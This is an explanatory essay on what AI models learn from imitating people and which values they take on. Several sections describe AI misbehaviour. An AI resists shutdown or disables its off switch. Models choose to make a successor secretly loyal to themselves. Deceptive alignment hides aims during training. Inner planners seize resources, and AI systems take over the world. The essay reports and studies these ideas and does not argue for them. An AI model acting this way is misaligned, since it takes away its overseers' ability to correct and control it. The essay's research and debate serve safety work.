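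Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions so that the correct response was always the same letter. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, as though it had learned the usual pattern of answers and made little use of the instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall a string of 256 digits, while most people can recall about seven. A faithful copy of a human learner would have the limits of human memory, and much of how people learn depends on how little they can hold in mind at once.

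Critics and defenders of Centaur can both cite good evidence because they want different things from it. It predicts choices very well in familiar kinds of experiment. But no experiment in its training data lasted long enough for anyone to learn a trade, so we can't learn much from it about the twenty years that Byrnes has in mind.

### Passing on knowledge and finding it

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, who study how children learn, made a similar distinction. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), they argued that language models are best thought of as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already found out. Children can learn by imitation too, but they also explore the world to find out what is true, and correct themselves when it surprises them.

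In one test, children aged 3 to 7, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is no use for this task. The children and adults mostly chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less often. In another test, children experimented to work out which blocks made a machine light up. Language models often failed to work out the rule from a written record of the same kind of evidence.

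In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and let them choose which blocks to try. The models did well when any one of certain blocks would set off the machine, but much worse when it took two blocks together, even when the evidence was just as good. Larger models had the same trouble. Adults make this mistake too, more often than children do, and the models seem to have learned it from training text written by adults. The bias shrank considerably when the researchers had a model list possible rules and cross off the ones that the evidence excluded.

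This partly supports Gopnik's contrast. Imitation passed on a bad habit of inquiry, but listing hypotheses and testing them, a good habit that people have also written about, corrected much of it. The contrast is less clear than it looked in 2023, since passing on what people know includes passing on how they find things out.

A model can also produce a new, true claim by guessing well, without exploring anything. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Some proposals exactly matched results that scientists published after the models' training data ended.

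Their explanation starts from facts that appear only once in the training data. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all, and a well-calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often things are true) will leave room for them. Some of what it says in that space will be true and some false. Under their assumptions:

> probability of stating a new truth ≤ β × (share of facts seen once + calibration error + a small sampling term)

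Here β is the highest chance that any plausible but unsettled guess is true. If a fifth of the training examples are facts that appear only once, β is 0.5, and the other terms are negligible, then the model will state a new truth at most 10% of the time. It also makes mistakes in a fixed ratio to these discoveries. If its plausible guesses are each 25% likely to be true, it makes three false ones for every discovery. As predicted, models made more discoveries when Uzunoglu and colleagues trained them on data with more facts that appear only once.

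So imitation can take a model beyond what anyone has told it. But a new formula for a material uses concepts people developed long ago, whereas inventing linear algebra required new concepts.

### Models that stop in 1930

Byrnes said that nobody had run his linear algebra experiment. It requires training a model that never had the relevant knowledge because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to behave as if it were living in an earlier year doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later years.

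The largest public attempt so far seems to be talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's theory of computing machines. They also mention a harder test from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

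They have already tried something close to Byrnes's experiment by asking models of this kind to write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They put a few example programs in the context and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. Results improved slowly as the models got larger, but every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. The most impressive answer came from talkie, which was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

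talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a comparison model with the same design and the same amount of training compute, but trained on modern text. Modern models did far better at Python, as one would expect given how much of it was in their training text.

These results look like what Byrnes would predict, although the test was hard. It gave talkie only a few examples rather than a textbook, and talkie is small by current standards. It was also trained on badly scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw machine-read text used computation only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

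Another difficulty is that text from after a model's cut-off date can leak into its training data. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations, presumably from old books with modern introductions or wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks, by checking how much probability a model assigns to each of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and whether it can answer questions about events after its cut-off. Leaks matter more when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model with a 1911 cut-off produced general relativity, people would suspect that its training data included later writing on the theory. Talkie's poor Python is harder to dismiss in this way, since a leak could only have improved it.

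Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) ran a smaller but much cleaner test in *Nothing from Something*. They trained small language models on 10,000 sums, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, and held back the number zero. The digit 0 appeared at the end of numbers like 10, but never as a number in its own right. They had first trained some of the models on ordinary English text, with almost all numerals and every mathematical symbol filtered out.

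None of the models could then handle sums like 2 + 6 + 0. They coped when the researchers held back a different digit, so missing digits in general weren't the problem. They improved substantially after further training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those already trained on English text needed about half as many examples as the others.

In this case, changing the weights taught the models something they couldn't work out with fixed weights, and imitating people's language helped them learn it faster. But this only weakly supports Byrnes, because Zeng and colleagues tested models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and didn't give them an explanation of zero to read first.

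Making an existing model forget something might take fewer resources than training a new one. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a theorem from a model, along with its paraphrases and the smaller results that lead to it, then asking the model to prove it again from the axioms and checking the proof with a program. It is hard to be sure that the theorem is gone, and a model that has only partly forgotten it might remember the proof instead of finding it.

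To test the large models people actually use, researchers have to rely on work published after the training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) tested research agents on the steps of 30 scientific papers, and all but one of the models did worse on papers published after their cut-off. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) disguised famous episodes from the history of science by changing the names. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two proposals reinterpreted the known facts, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. It was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time with the names changed, which is no better than chance. The test used only five episodes, and a larger model might do better, but this one seems to have recalled the history rather than judged the ideas.

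These results seem to conflict with what the strongest systems did in 2026. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that such models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a construction concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. These contributions show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. Byrnes made a narrower claim. He doubts that a model can invent new concepts and build on them, and mathematicians had already posed both problems using existing concepts. Developers also train their leading models heavily with reward, so successes like these can't show what imitation achieves alone.

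### Moving what was read into the weights

If the problem is that weights stay fixed, developers could change them while the model is in use. The long-standing worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks when it learns a new one. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that this worry is partly out of date, because larger pretrained networks forget much less than the small ones researchers used to study. On this account, models are still bad at learning cumulatively. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models get less help than one might hope from the vast number of tasks they have trained on.

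In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, which converts a document into changes to a language model's weights almost instantly. A second network uses the document to produce a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. Sakana trained this network so that the language model, given the adapter instead of the document, would answer as it would with the document in its prompt.

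Doc-to-LoRA is imitation, then, but the demonstrator is the same model with more to read. Other ways of changing the weights have other targets:

| Method | What training pushes the model towards | Is it imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on new text | The words that the authors wrote | Yes, of people |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Its own answers with the document in view | Yes, of itself |
| SEAL | Its own notes on new material, of a kind that has improved its results | Partly |
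| Cursor's updates | Code suggestions that users responded well to | No |

In SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, a model writes its own training material and is trained by reinforcement learning to write material that improves its performance. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has used its customers' sessions to update its model by reinforcement learning as often as every five hours.

Byrnes finds methods like Doc-to-LoRA interesting but doesn't count them as the kind of learning he means. One reason to agree is that a model imitating the answers it gives with a document in its context can't understand the document any better than it did when giving those answers. If the model couldn't make sense of the linear algebra textbook in its context, the adapter will reproduce that failure.

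But a developer could try going through the book one chapter at a time. The model would read the chapter on matrices, work exercises, and train on its correct answers. It would then read the next chapter with changed weights, so it would no longer have to work out what a matrix is before starting on eigenvectors. Each round would be imitation, and the layers it had used to work out one chapter would be free for the next.

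Byrnes accepts that such a loop would be real continual learning, because code keeps changing the weights, but he doesn't believe a closed system of language models could use one to invent useful concepts and keep building on them. When someone cited a newly published system that seemed to make progress in mathematics this way, he noted that it relied on a program to check its proofs, and that people did mathematics for centuries without one. He ended by saying that time would tell.

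The loop needs something to pick out the right answers, such as a proof checker, a textbook's answer key or a teacher.

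## Whose values should a machine apply to what it copies?

Unlike the apprentice, who salts her soup to her own taste, a machine starts with no taste of its own. It could take on the values of the people it copies, or work out those of the person it serves. Its designers could also write values into a reward, or train it to have a certain character. One way to compare these options is to ask what the machine would do under each when the people it copies are wrong, when they disagree, or when they would have acted differently in its place.

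### Taking on the demonstrators' values

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, because a model that learns which word comes next also becomes more likely to write it. He thinks nothing like this could happen in a person, because there is no straightforward way to translate predictions of sights and sounds into muscle commands.

Suppose a woman with no social instincts sees a man, Ahmed, standing in a queue. She learns that he gets an ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds his being there, and she may also work out what he wants. None of this gives her a reason to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream. In Byrnes's terms, she has learned a lot about what is the case but nothing about what she ought to do. Understanding Ahmed's mind doesn't change that, just as hunters can understand an animal well and still kill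 it.

Most people would react differently. They might feel sorry for Ahmed because he looks sad, or decide that only losers queue for ice cream. Byrnes attributes these reactions to inborn social drives. A machine that learned only from reward and had no such drives would be like the woman who learns only where to get ice cream.

A pretrained language model is a third case. If people in its training text join queues for ice cream, it will write as someone who joins them, though it has never been rewarded with ice cream. Byrnes thinks the model picks up human-like desires and habits along with the behaviour, because they produced the behaviour in people. This is part of why he thinks today's models are mostly nice. People who act kindly in ordinary text usually aren't plotting anything, so a model that continues the text usually won't write a betrayal.

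Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether changing a language model's training text changes its values. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or described sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which together made up about 9% of the collection. For two others, they kept everything and added computer-written news stories, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's added documents showed AI systems behaving badly when facing a high-stakes choice, while the other's showed them behaving well and explained why they had rejected the alternative.

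Tice's team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, it was designing its own successor and could make the new system loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. These are the rates at which the models chose the bad action:

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
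|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents gave thousands of answers to each scenario in the middle column, so the 9% could mostly reflect practice on the test. The 6% is better evidence, because Tice's team wrote no documents for those scenarios. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. A model that has never read about an AI facing such a choice may have little to guide it when it faces one.

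The effect persisted after further training. All the models went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences, and Tice's team then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with ordinary training text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice's team suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's training text included plenty of it.

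These were small models choosing between two written options, and they had no RL on verifiable rewards, which might have weakened the effect. Still, the results suggest that a model draws on what its training text says about the kind of character it has been told to play, rather than taking on the average values of everyone who wrote that text.

A prompt can determine whose values the model uses, which helps when demonstrators disagree, but someone else can write a prompt that brings out a worse character. When all the demonstrators are wrong in the same way, the model has no basis for correcting them.

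Perhaps the worst problem is that people would often behave differently in the machine's place. Someone whose life is threatened will usually resist, and most readers will think she is right to. If a model copies this and resists being switched off, it has applied a reasonable human value where its developers don't want it. Tice's documents address this by showing what an AI should do, but somebody had to decide what that was. Tice and colleagues say that finding the best values to aim for is an important open problem, and they don't attempt it.

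### Getting coffee for somebody else

A robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee. If it then adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would want coffee too, which would not help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to argue that a robot should learn a person's values without making them its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the paper, has made this point central to his work on AI safety.

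Their proposal, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the same reward at each step:

> R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ is what the person cares about. She knows θ, but the robot doesn't. The robot always tries to bring about what she values, and its estimate of θ improves as it watches her.

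The paper illustrates this with an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She can make two items, in any mix, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that took this as an ordinary expert demonstration would conclude that she probably prefers staples by a wide margin, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better this way, giving up 0.02 on her own work to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

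So doing the job as well as possible may not be the best way to teach the robot. The example also shows how an assistance game handles a difference in ability. A clone would try to make two items because she did, but this robot can make many more, and it uses her two items to decide what to make.

Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell points out that a robot with a fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it's switched off. Suppose instead that a robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value to her is 2. If it waits, and she knows which case is true, she will allow the plan if it's good and stop it if it's bad, so the expected value is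 6.

But this reason for waiting depends on her judgement. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead without her.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple worlds. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The program learned to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then searched ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess. In simulation it built about 26% of the house, while an assistant trained by imitation built about 3%.

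Real people rated the program's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The comparison is slightly unfair to imitation, because the imitator had only nine recorded sessions of the human expert to learn from. When a person removed one block from a wall that the program had built too high, the program took down the others.

The program also relied on imitation. To train an assistant, Laidlaw's team needed a simulated person for it to practise with, but simulations based on the assumption that people build efficiently were poor at predicting what real players did. The simulations that produced the best assistants combined planning with behaviour cloning of five real players. Imitation therefore provides a model of the person, which the assistant uses to decide how to help her.

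Computing the best behaviour is still difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls full planning for these games intractable while a robot is running, and gives an exact solution for cases where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that fast algorithms can approach about 63% of the best possible result in one repeated version of the games. No fast algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

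### One behaviour, many explanations

Faster computers wouldn't remove another difficulty, which is that a person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it. An observer sees only the combination. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as:

> p(R) = π

R is the person's reward, π is her policy, and p, the "planner", is whatever turns one into the other, including all her biases and mistakes. Even if a robot knew π perfectly, it would have one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the cook salts his soup heavily every day. All of these explanations predict that exactly:

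| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Salty soup | He picks what he likes best | Add salt |
| Mild soup | He always picks what he likes least | Leave the salt out |
| Nothing in particular | He salts out of habit | It makes no difference |
| Salty soup, but good health more | He gives in to temptation | Perhaps hide the salt |

More observation doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever the person does next. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse RL, which a researcher can often reduce by watching an expert in more situations, but only if she can assume that the expert chooses well.

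Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the robot can't rule out the silly explanations by preferring the simplest one. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the cook's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "He wants to do exactly what he does" is barely longer than that description, so it is among the simplest. An explanation that most people would accept has to be longer, because it also says which of his actions are mistakes.

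The opposite explanation, that he wants to avoid salt and consistently chooses what he doesn't want, is hardly more complicated either than the sensible one, that he wants salt and chooses well. A programmer can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of both the wants and the way of choosing, and the resulting behaviour is the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't get from watching behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. A language model might pick them up from text, which is full of people judging one another's mistakes. But the model would then be using the writers' values to decide what its user really wants.

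An assistance game can therefore help when the demonstrator is wrong, but only if someone has correctly described how she goes wrong. This was fairly easy in Laidlaw's experiment, because the person's goal was a plan on her screen and a misplaced block was plainly a mistake. The cook's use of salt is harder to judge, because his doctor and his friends might disagree about whether it is a mistake.

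The basic game also has only one person. Hadfield-Menell's team mention a version in which the robot serves several people with competing aims, but leave it for later work. If the cook and the apprentice share a pot of soup, a robot can't determine how much salt to add just by learning both their tastes perfectly. It also needs a rule for weighing one person against another, which it can't learn from either person's behaviour.

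The formal game also treats θ as fixed. People can come to value things because they have seen others choose them, so an assistant's choices could change the tastes it is trying to learn. In situations nobody has met before, people may have no taste to discover. *What is narrow value learning?* points out that we haven't yet developed criteria for judging such situations.

### Writing the values into a reward

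Designers could choose the values themselves instead of having the machine infer them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works well for Go, but outside games, an objective that sounds sensible can have a silly best solution. For example, if designers reward a cleaning robot for every bit of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again.

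Byrnes thinks we will nevertheless have to solve this problem. He expects future AI to learn by RL, as he thinks the brain does, without the imitation of text that makes current models seem nice. Such a system would watch people as the woman watched Ahmed, and learn how they work without coming to care about them. Any kindness would have to come from its reward function. He says the code will have an empty space for that function, and nobody knows what to write there to stop the system from trying to kill everyone.

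Byrnes looks for clues in people, whose inborn rewards at least sometimes lead to compassion. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two of these rewards that he would like to adapt. With Sympathy Reward, a person feels good when she thinks a friend is happy and bad when she thinks he is suffering. With Approval Reward, she feels good when she thinks someone she likes or admires thinks well of her. Byrnes would leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights, as well as teenage angst.

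Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful system, because the most effective way to make everyone feel good might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. Approval is supposed to prevent this by leading people to take pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want, even when nobody is watching.

But Byrnes has wavered on whether it would work in a machine far more powerful than we are. He says when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A system that knew it could never get caught might not imagine this. If it wanted admiration, brainwashing people might be the easiest way to get it. He also notes, however, that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character without trying to brainwash them.

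The reward would also have to determine whose welfare counts. It would have to keep the system from being as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. But if it covered too many things, the system might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Such a reward may also be hard to write because it depends on what the learner is thinking. Most textbook rewards depend only on what an agent does or what happens in the world, and *Reward Function Design* calls these "behaviorist". On Byrnes's theory, the brain rewards a person for thinking about a friend's happiness, so it must somehow detect what the thought is about. He guesses that the human version amounts to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* places its centre in a few hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus. *We need a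 field of Reward Function Design* says the theory needs much more experimental data.

A commenter on that essay doubted that a very capable system could safely maximise any single number, however cleverly the number was designed. Byrnes partly answers this by combining competing drives, but he doesn't claim to have found a mixture that stays balanced as the system grows more capable.

A machine with a designed reward doesn't have to copy its demonstrators' mistakes, because seeing someone do something gives it no reason to do the same. Adding Approval Reward would bring back some of those mistakes, because someone who wants her friends' approval will copy their errors as well as their skills. If her friends disagree, she will side with those she admires most. Byrnes hopes for a system more like a disagreeable nerd, who takes pride in finding out what is true because she loves the subject,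 whatever her friends think of it.

He also says that the same drives could produce different behaviour in a machine, because people develop in human bodies, among other people of roughly equal power. Giving a machine even a perfect copy of the human reward would therefore have uncertain results.

### Training a character

Most developers of language models try to give them a character. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants them to have. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The next stage works like RLHF, except that a model rather than a person judges which answers better fit the principles.

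If Byrnes is right that later training mostly selects among patterns from pretraining, training a model on a constitution that includes honesty can make it honest because the pretraining text contains many honest people. There would be far fewer relevant patterns to select from if the constitution included a virtue that nobody had ever written about.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that character training comes too late, because the model has already absorbed a jumble of values from many authors. They think this is why people can so easily talk models into misbehaving. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that all of it is written from the point of view of a single "I" with consistent values.

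The model would read a first-person account of someone sitting down to read *Moby Dick*, for example, instead of the bare text. In conversations, the narrator would be a student or grandchild. The material would get harder, starting with what honesty means and ending with ethical dilemmas in medicine or law. In one sample, the narrator reads about the life of a scientist who falsified data and sees how each lie required more lies.

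That sample is closer to what the apprentice does than anything in ordinary pretraining. A model trained on the biography alone would learn to continue the story of a cheat, whereas one trained with the narrator added would learn to continue the thoughts of someone who has read about a cheat and disapproves. The bad behaviour stays in the text, but the model learns to predict a judgement of it. Most people watching Ahmed's queue similarly judge what they see.

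Aydin and his colleagues ran no experiments, but Tice's results bear on their proposal. The results support the idea that pretraining text can shape a model's character, and that including examples of good conduct helps more than leaving out examples of bad conduct. They give less support to starting with the first token. When Tice's team added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as many of them, the finished model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when good examples were included throughout. The good examples also didn't prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general. Tice's documents had no continuous narrator, though, so they don't fully test the proposal.

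The proposal also needs a source of values. Nobody could rewrite trillions of words by hand, so Aydin's team suggest using an existing model, which would pass on its own values as it rewrites. They say these values are superficial in the existing model but would go much deeper in the new one. Even if that works, the new model would also inherit any mistakes in those values at the same greater depth.

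A model with a good character may be able to identify the demonstrators' mistakes, provided that the people who formed its character were right about the matter. If the demonstrators disagree, the developer has already taken a side, perhaps without noticing. Aydin's team accept that their method requires committing to particular values at the outset, and that a model trained this way would be harder to adapt to other purposes. A company that wanted one base model for many products, or a country with different customs, might reasonably object.

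Character training handles the difference between people and machines better, because developers can write about situations that only an AI would face. Tice's team, for example, wrote about the design of a successor. But developers can write only about situations they have thought of, and in others they rely on the character to carry over.

Developers can combine these approaches, and the apprentice's case suggests why they might need to. If she cooks only for herself, her own taste is enough. When she cooks for guests, she has to find out how they like their soup, as in an assistance game. But knowing their preferences isn't enough if one guest wants it salty and another's doctor has told him to avoid salt. A considerate cook would probably use very little and put the salt on the table. That solution comes from her character, and it works only because each guest can salt his own bowl. A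 machine advising a government on how much salt to allow in bread would have to choose one amount for everybody.

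## Is imitation safer than learning from reward?

The way developers train a machine can affect whether it acts on the values they choose. Suppose a restaurant pays its cook for every plate that comes back clean. He can earn the money by making good soup, or by scraping leftovers into the bin before anyone counts the plates. An apprentice who only copied other cooks would scrape plates about as often as they do, however much scraping paid. Some researchers likewise think imitation is the safer way to train powerful AI, because it favours what people already do, whereas reward favours anything that scores well, including methods nobody foresaw.

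### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. They define an imitation learner as a supervised learning algorithm that developers train to act as a human would. Developers try to make it as human-like as possible, whereas in reinforcement learning they try to make an agent as competent as possible. Today's leading language models don't meet this definition because developers train them on reward after pretraining.

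Their main argument is that imitators are trained to be hard to tell apart from people, and an imitator that gained total control over humanity and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would let everyone die if they did.

One weakness of the argument is that nobody has ever had that much power, so there is no data on what people would do with it. Some would probably become tyrants. The argument still holds, because it requires only that few people would accept extinction, but it is less reassuring to anyone who also worries about tyranny. It also barely accounts for the number of copies. A million fast copies of a person might change the world in ways no single person could, without any copy acting out of character.

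Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators could still be dangerous. Several of these depend on some part of the imitator having aims of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. In his argument, the part that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and it might realise that it could predict better if it controlled all the world's computers.

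Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. It may know a great deal about the Earth, including that a computer there is running it. But to plan a takeover, it would also need to know how the world would change if it chose differently, and it has never observed such an effect. It also has no use for anything that happens after the prediction is finished.

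In 2023 Yudkowsky made a simpler argument, that a system able to imitate people making plans must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict the emails someone would write to get computers built, an imitator may have to work out how to get them built, but the plan has no effect unless something sends the emails. This reply is weaker if the imitator has an email account, though the emails it sends should still be its predictions of what a person would send.

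Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another risk, deceptive alignment, in 2019. A part of a network with its own aims might behave well during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursue those aims once people are using the system. Hubinger's team wrote about reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter adapted the argument to imitation in order to answer it. They say that during training, the deceptive part would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They argue that since this takes no skill, training should gradually replace the deceptive part with something more useful. They admit the argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

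Paul Christiano argues that a good predictor has to consider many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings somewhere are broadcasting the data on purpose, hoping to win the predictor's trust and later deliberately insert a harmful error. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose which world to imitate, so an explanation that includes the same choice of world but leaves out the beings is simpler and fits the data equally well. If it weren't simpler, they argue, we would have to suspect that such beings were feeding us our own experiences. Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

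The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a language model that comes to believe it is in a story about an AI taking over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of the author wouldn't either. That seems right for a pure imitator, but it is less reassuring for a model that takes its character from text and has learned from reward how to do things the author couldn't.

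### Copying a planner

The sixth argument comes from a short post by the AI researcher David Krueger, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate them should learn something like their planning. It probably won't learn this process exactly, and if its version has slightly different aims or limits, the result could be a dangerous planner that nobody intended to build.

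Krueger gives the example of a person who looks only a certain distance ahead, or who can be satisfied. Suppose a cook wants soup on the table by seven and stops caring once it is there. An imitator might learn to plan for soup at seven without learning when to stop. The two would act the same on an ordinary evening, but an imitator with far more power than a cook might secure the world's supply of ingredients to make sure the soup is ready.

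Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has similarly argued that an imitator's values and plans have to match people's in typical cases, because otherwise it would imitate badly, but could be very different in extreme cases. He added that the existence of such an AI could itself push the world towards such cases. He thought the same problem would arise if people trained a system by approving or disapproving of each action, because predicting their approval also requires a model of how they think about consequences.

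Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned in the way this argument requires. People who work for hours on a paper don't first take over the world to make sure that it gets finished. An unlimited planner in the cook's place would presumably be gathering money and allies, so data showing the cook making soup would count against that explanation. They also doubt that a learner would pick the wrong planner because it is close to the right one. They expect an advanced learner to make any small change that would help its explanation fit the data better.

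Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Cohen and Hutter mean a system that imitates people well, including in situations its data doesn't cover. If a system planned like a cook in the kitchen but planned to seize power in other settings, they would call it a poor imitator. Krueger and Demski mean whatever developers get when they train a large network on human behaviour. Both sides could accept that a nearly perfect imitator is safe and that a flawed one might not be.

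They also seem to agree that a good copy of a person will do some planning. Their factual disagreement is about which planner training finds and what mistakes it makes. A neural network might learn in jumps, learning to plan in general before it learns the limits people put on their planning, and it could be dangerous in the meantime. A mild error, such as looking ahead ten years instead of five, would also be harder to detect in the data than a wish to take over the world.

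The driving model learned to brake whenever the brake light was on, which is evidence that imitators can learn the wrong rule when it fits almost all their data. That mistake made the model a bad driver, whereas Krueger worries about mistakes that would leave an imitator good at pursuing something else. But he wrote that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless, that developers could choose models unable to plan in this way, and that he was very uncertain how much the problem mattered.

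### An imitator that asks for help

One response to the inner-planner problem is to have the imitator stop when it isn't sure what the person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that does this and proves that it stays close to its demonstrator.

The imitator starts with a list of possible descriptions of the cook, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it is. It works as follows:

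1. Whenever it sees the cook choose an action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes seriously every description whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all those that are at least as plausible, where α is a small number.
3. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these descriptions gives.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the cook to choose.

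Suppose one description gives a 70% chance that the cook will add salt now, and another gives 60%. The imitator adds salt 60% of the time, leaves it out 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 10%. If a third description gives a 100% chance that the cook will set fire to the kitchen, the lowest probability for every action is zero, so the imitator always asks. When the cook adds salt, the imitator discards the third description. An inner planner in one of the descriptions could therefore make the imitator ask unnecessary questions, but couldn't make it act.

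This works only while the true description of the cook is among those the imitator takes seriously. If w is the weight it gave the true description at the start, then:

> chance that the true description always stays in the group ≥ 1 − α/w

With w at 1 in 1,000 and α at 1 in 100,000, the chance is at least 99%. While the true description is there, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the cook would be to choose it. The paper also proves that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the cook in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although this guarantee gets stronger only slowly as the event gets rarer.

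An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so the paper also limits how often it asks. If q is the probability of asking at a given step, then on average:

> sum of q³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The imitator therefore asks questions less often over time, though it may never stop. But the limit is very loose. With two possible actions and the numbers above, it would allow the imitator to ask at every step for about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps, which is over a trillion years at one step per second.

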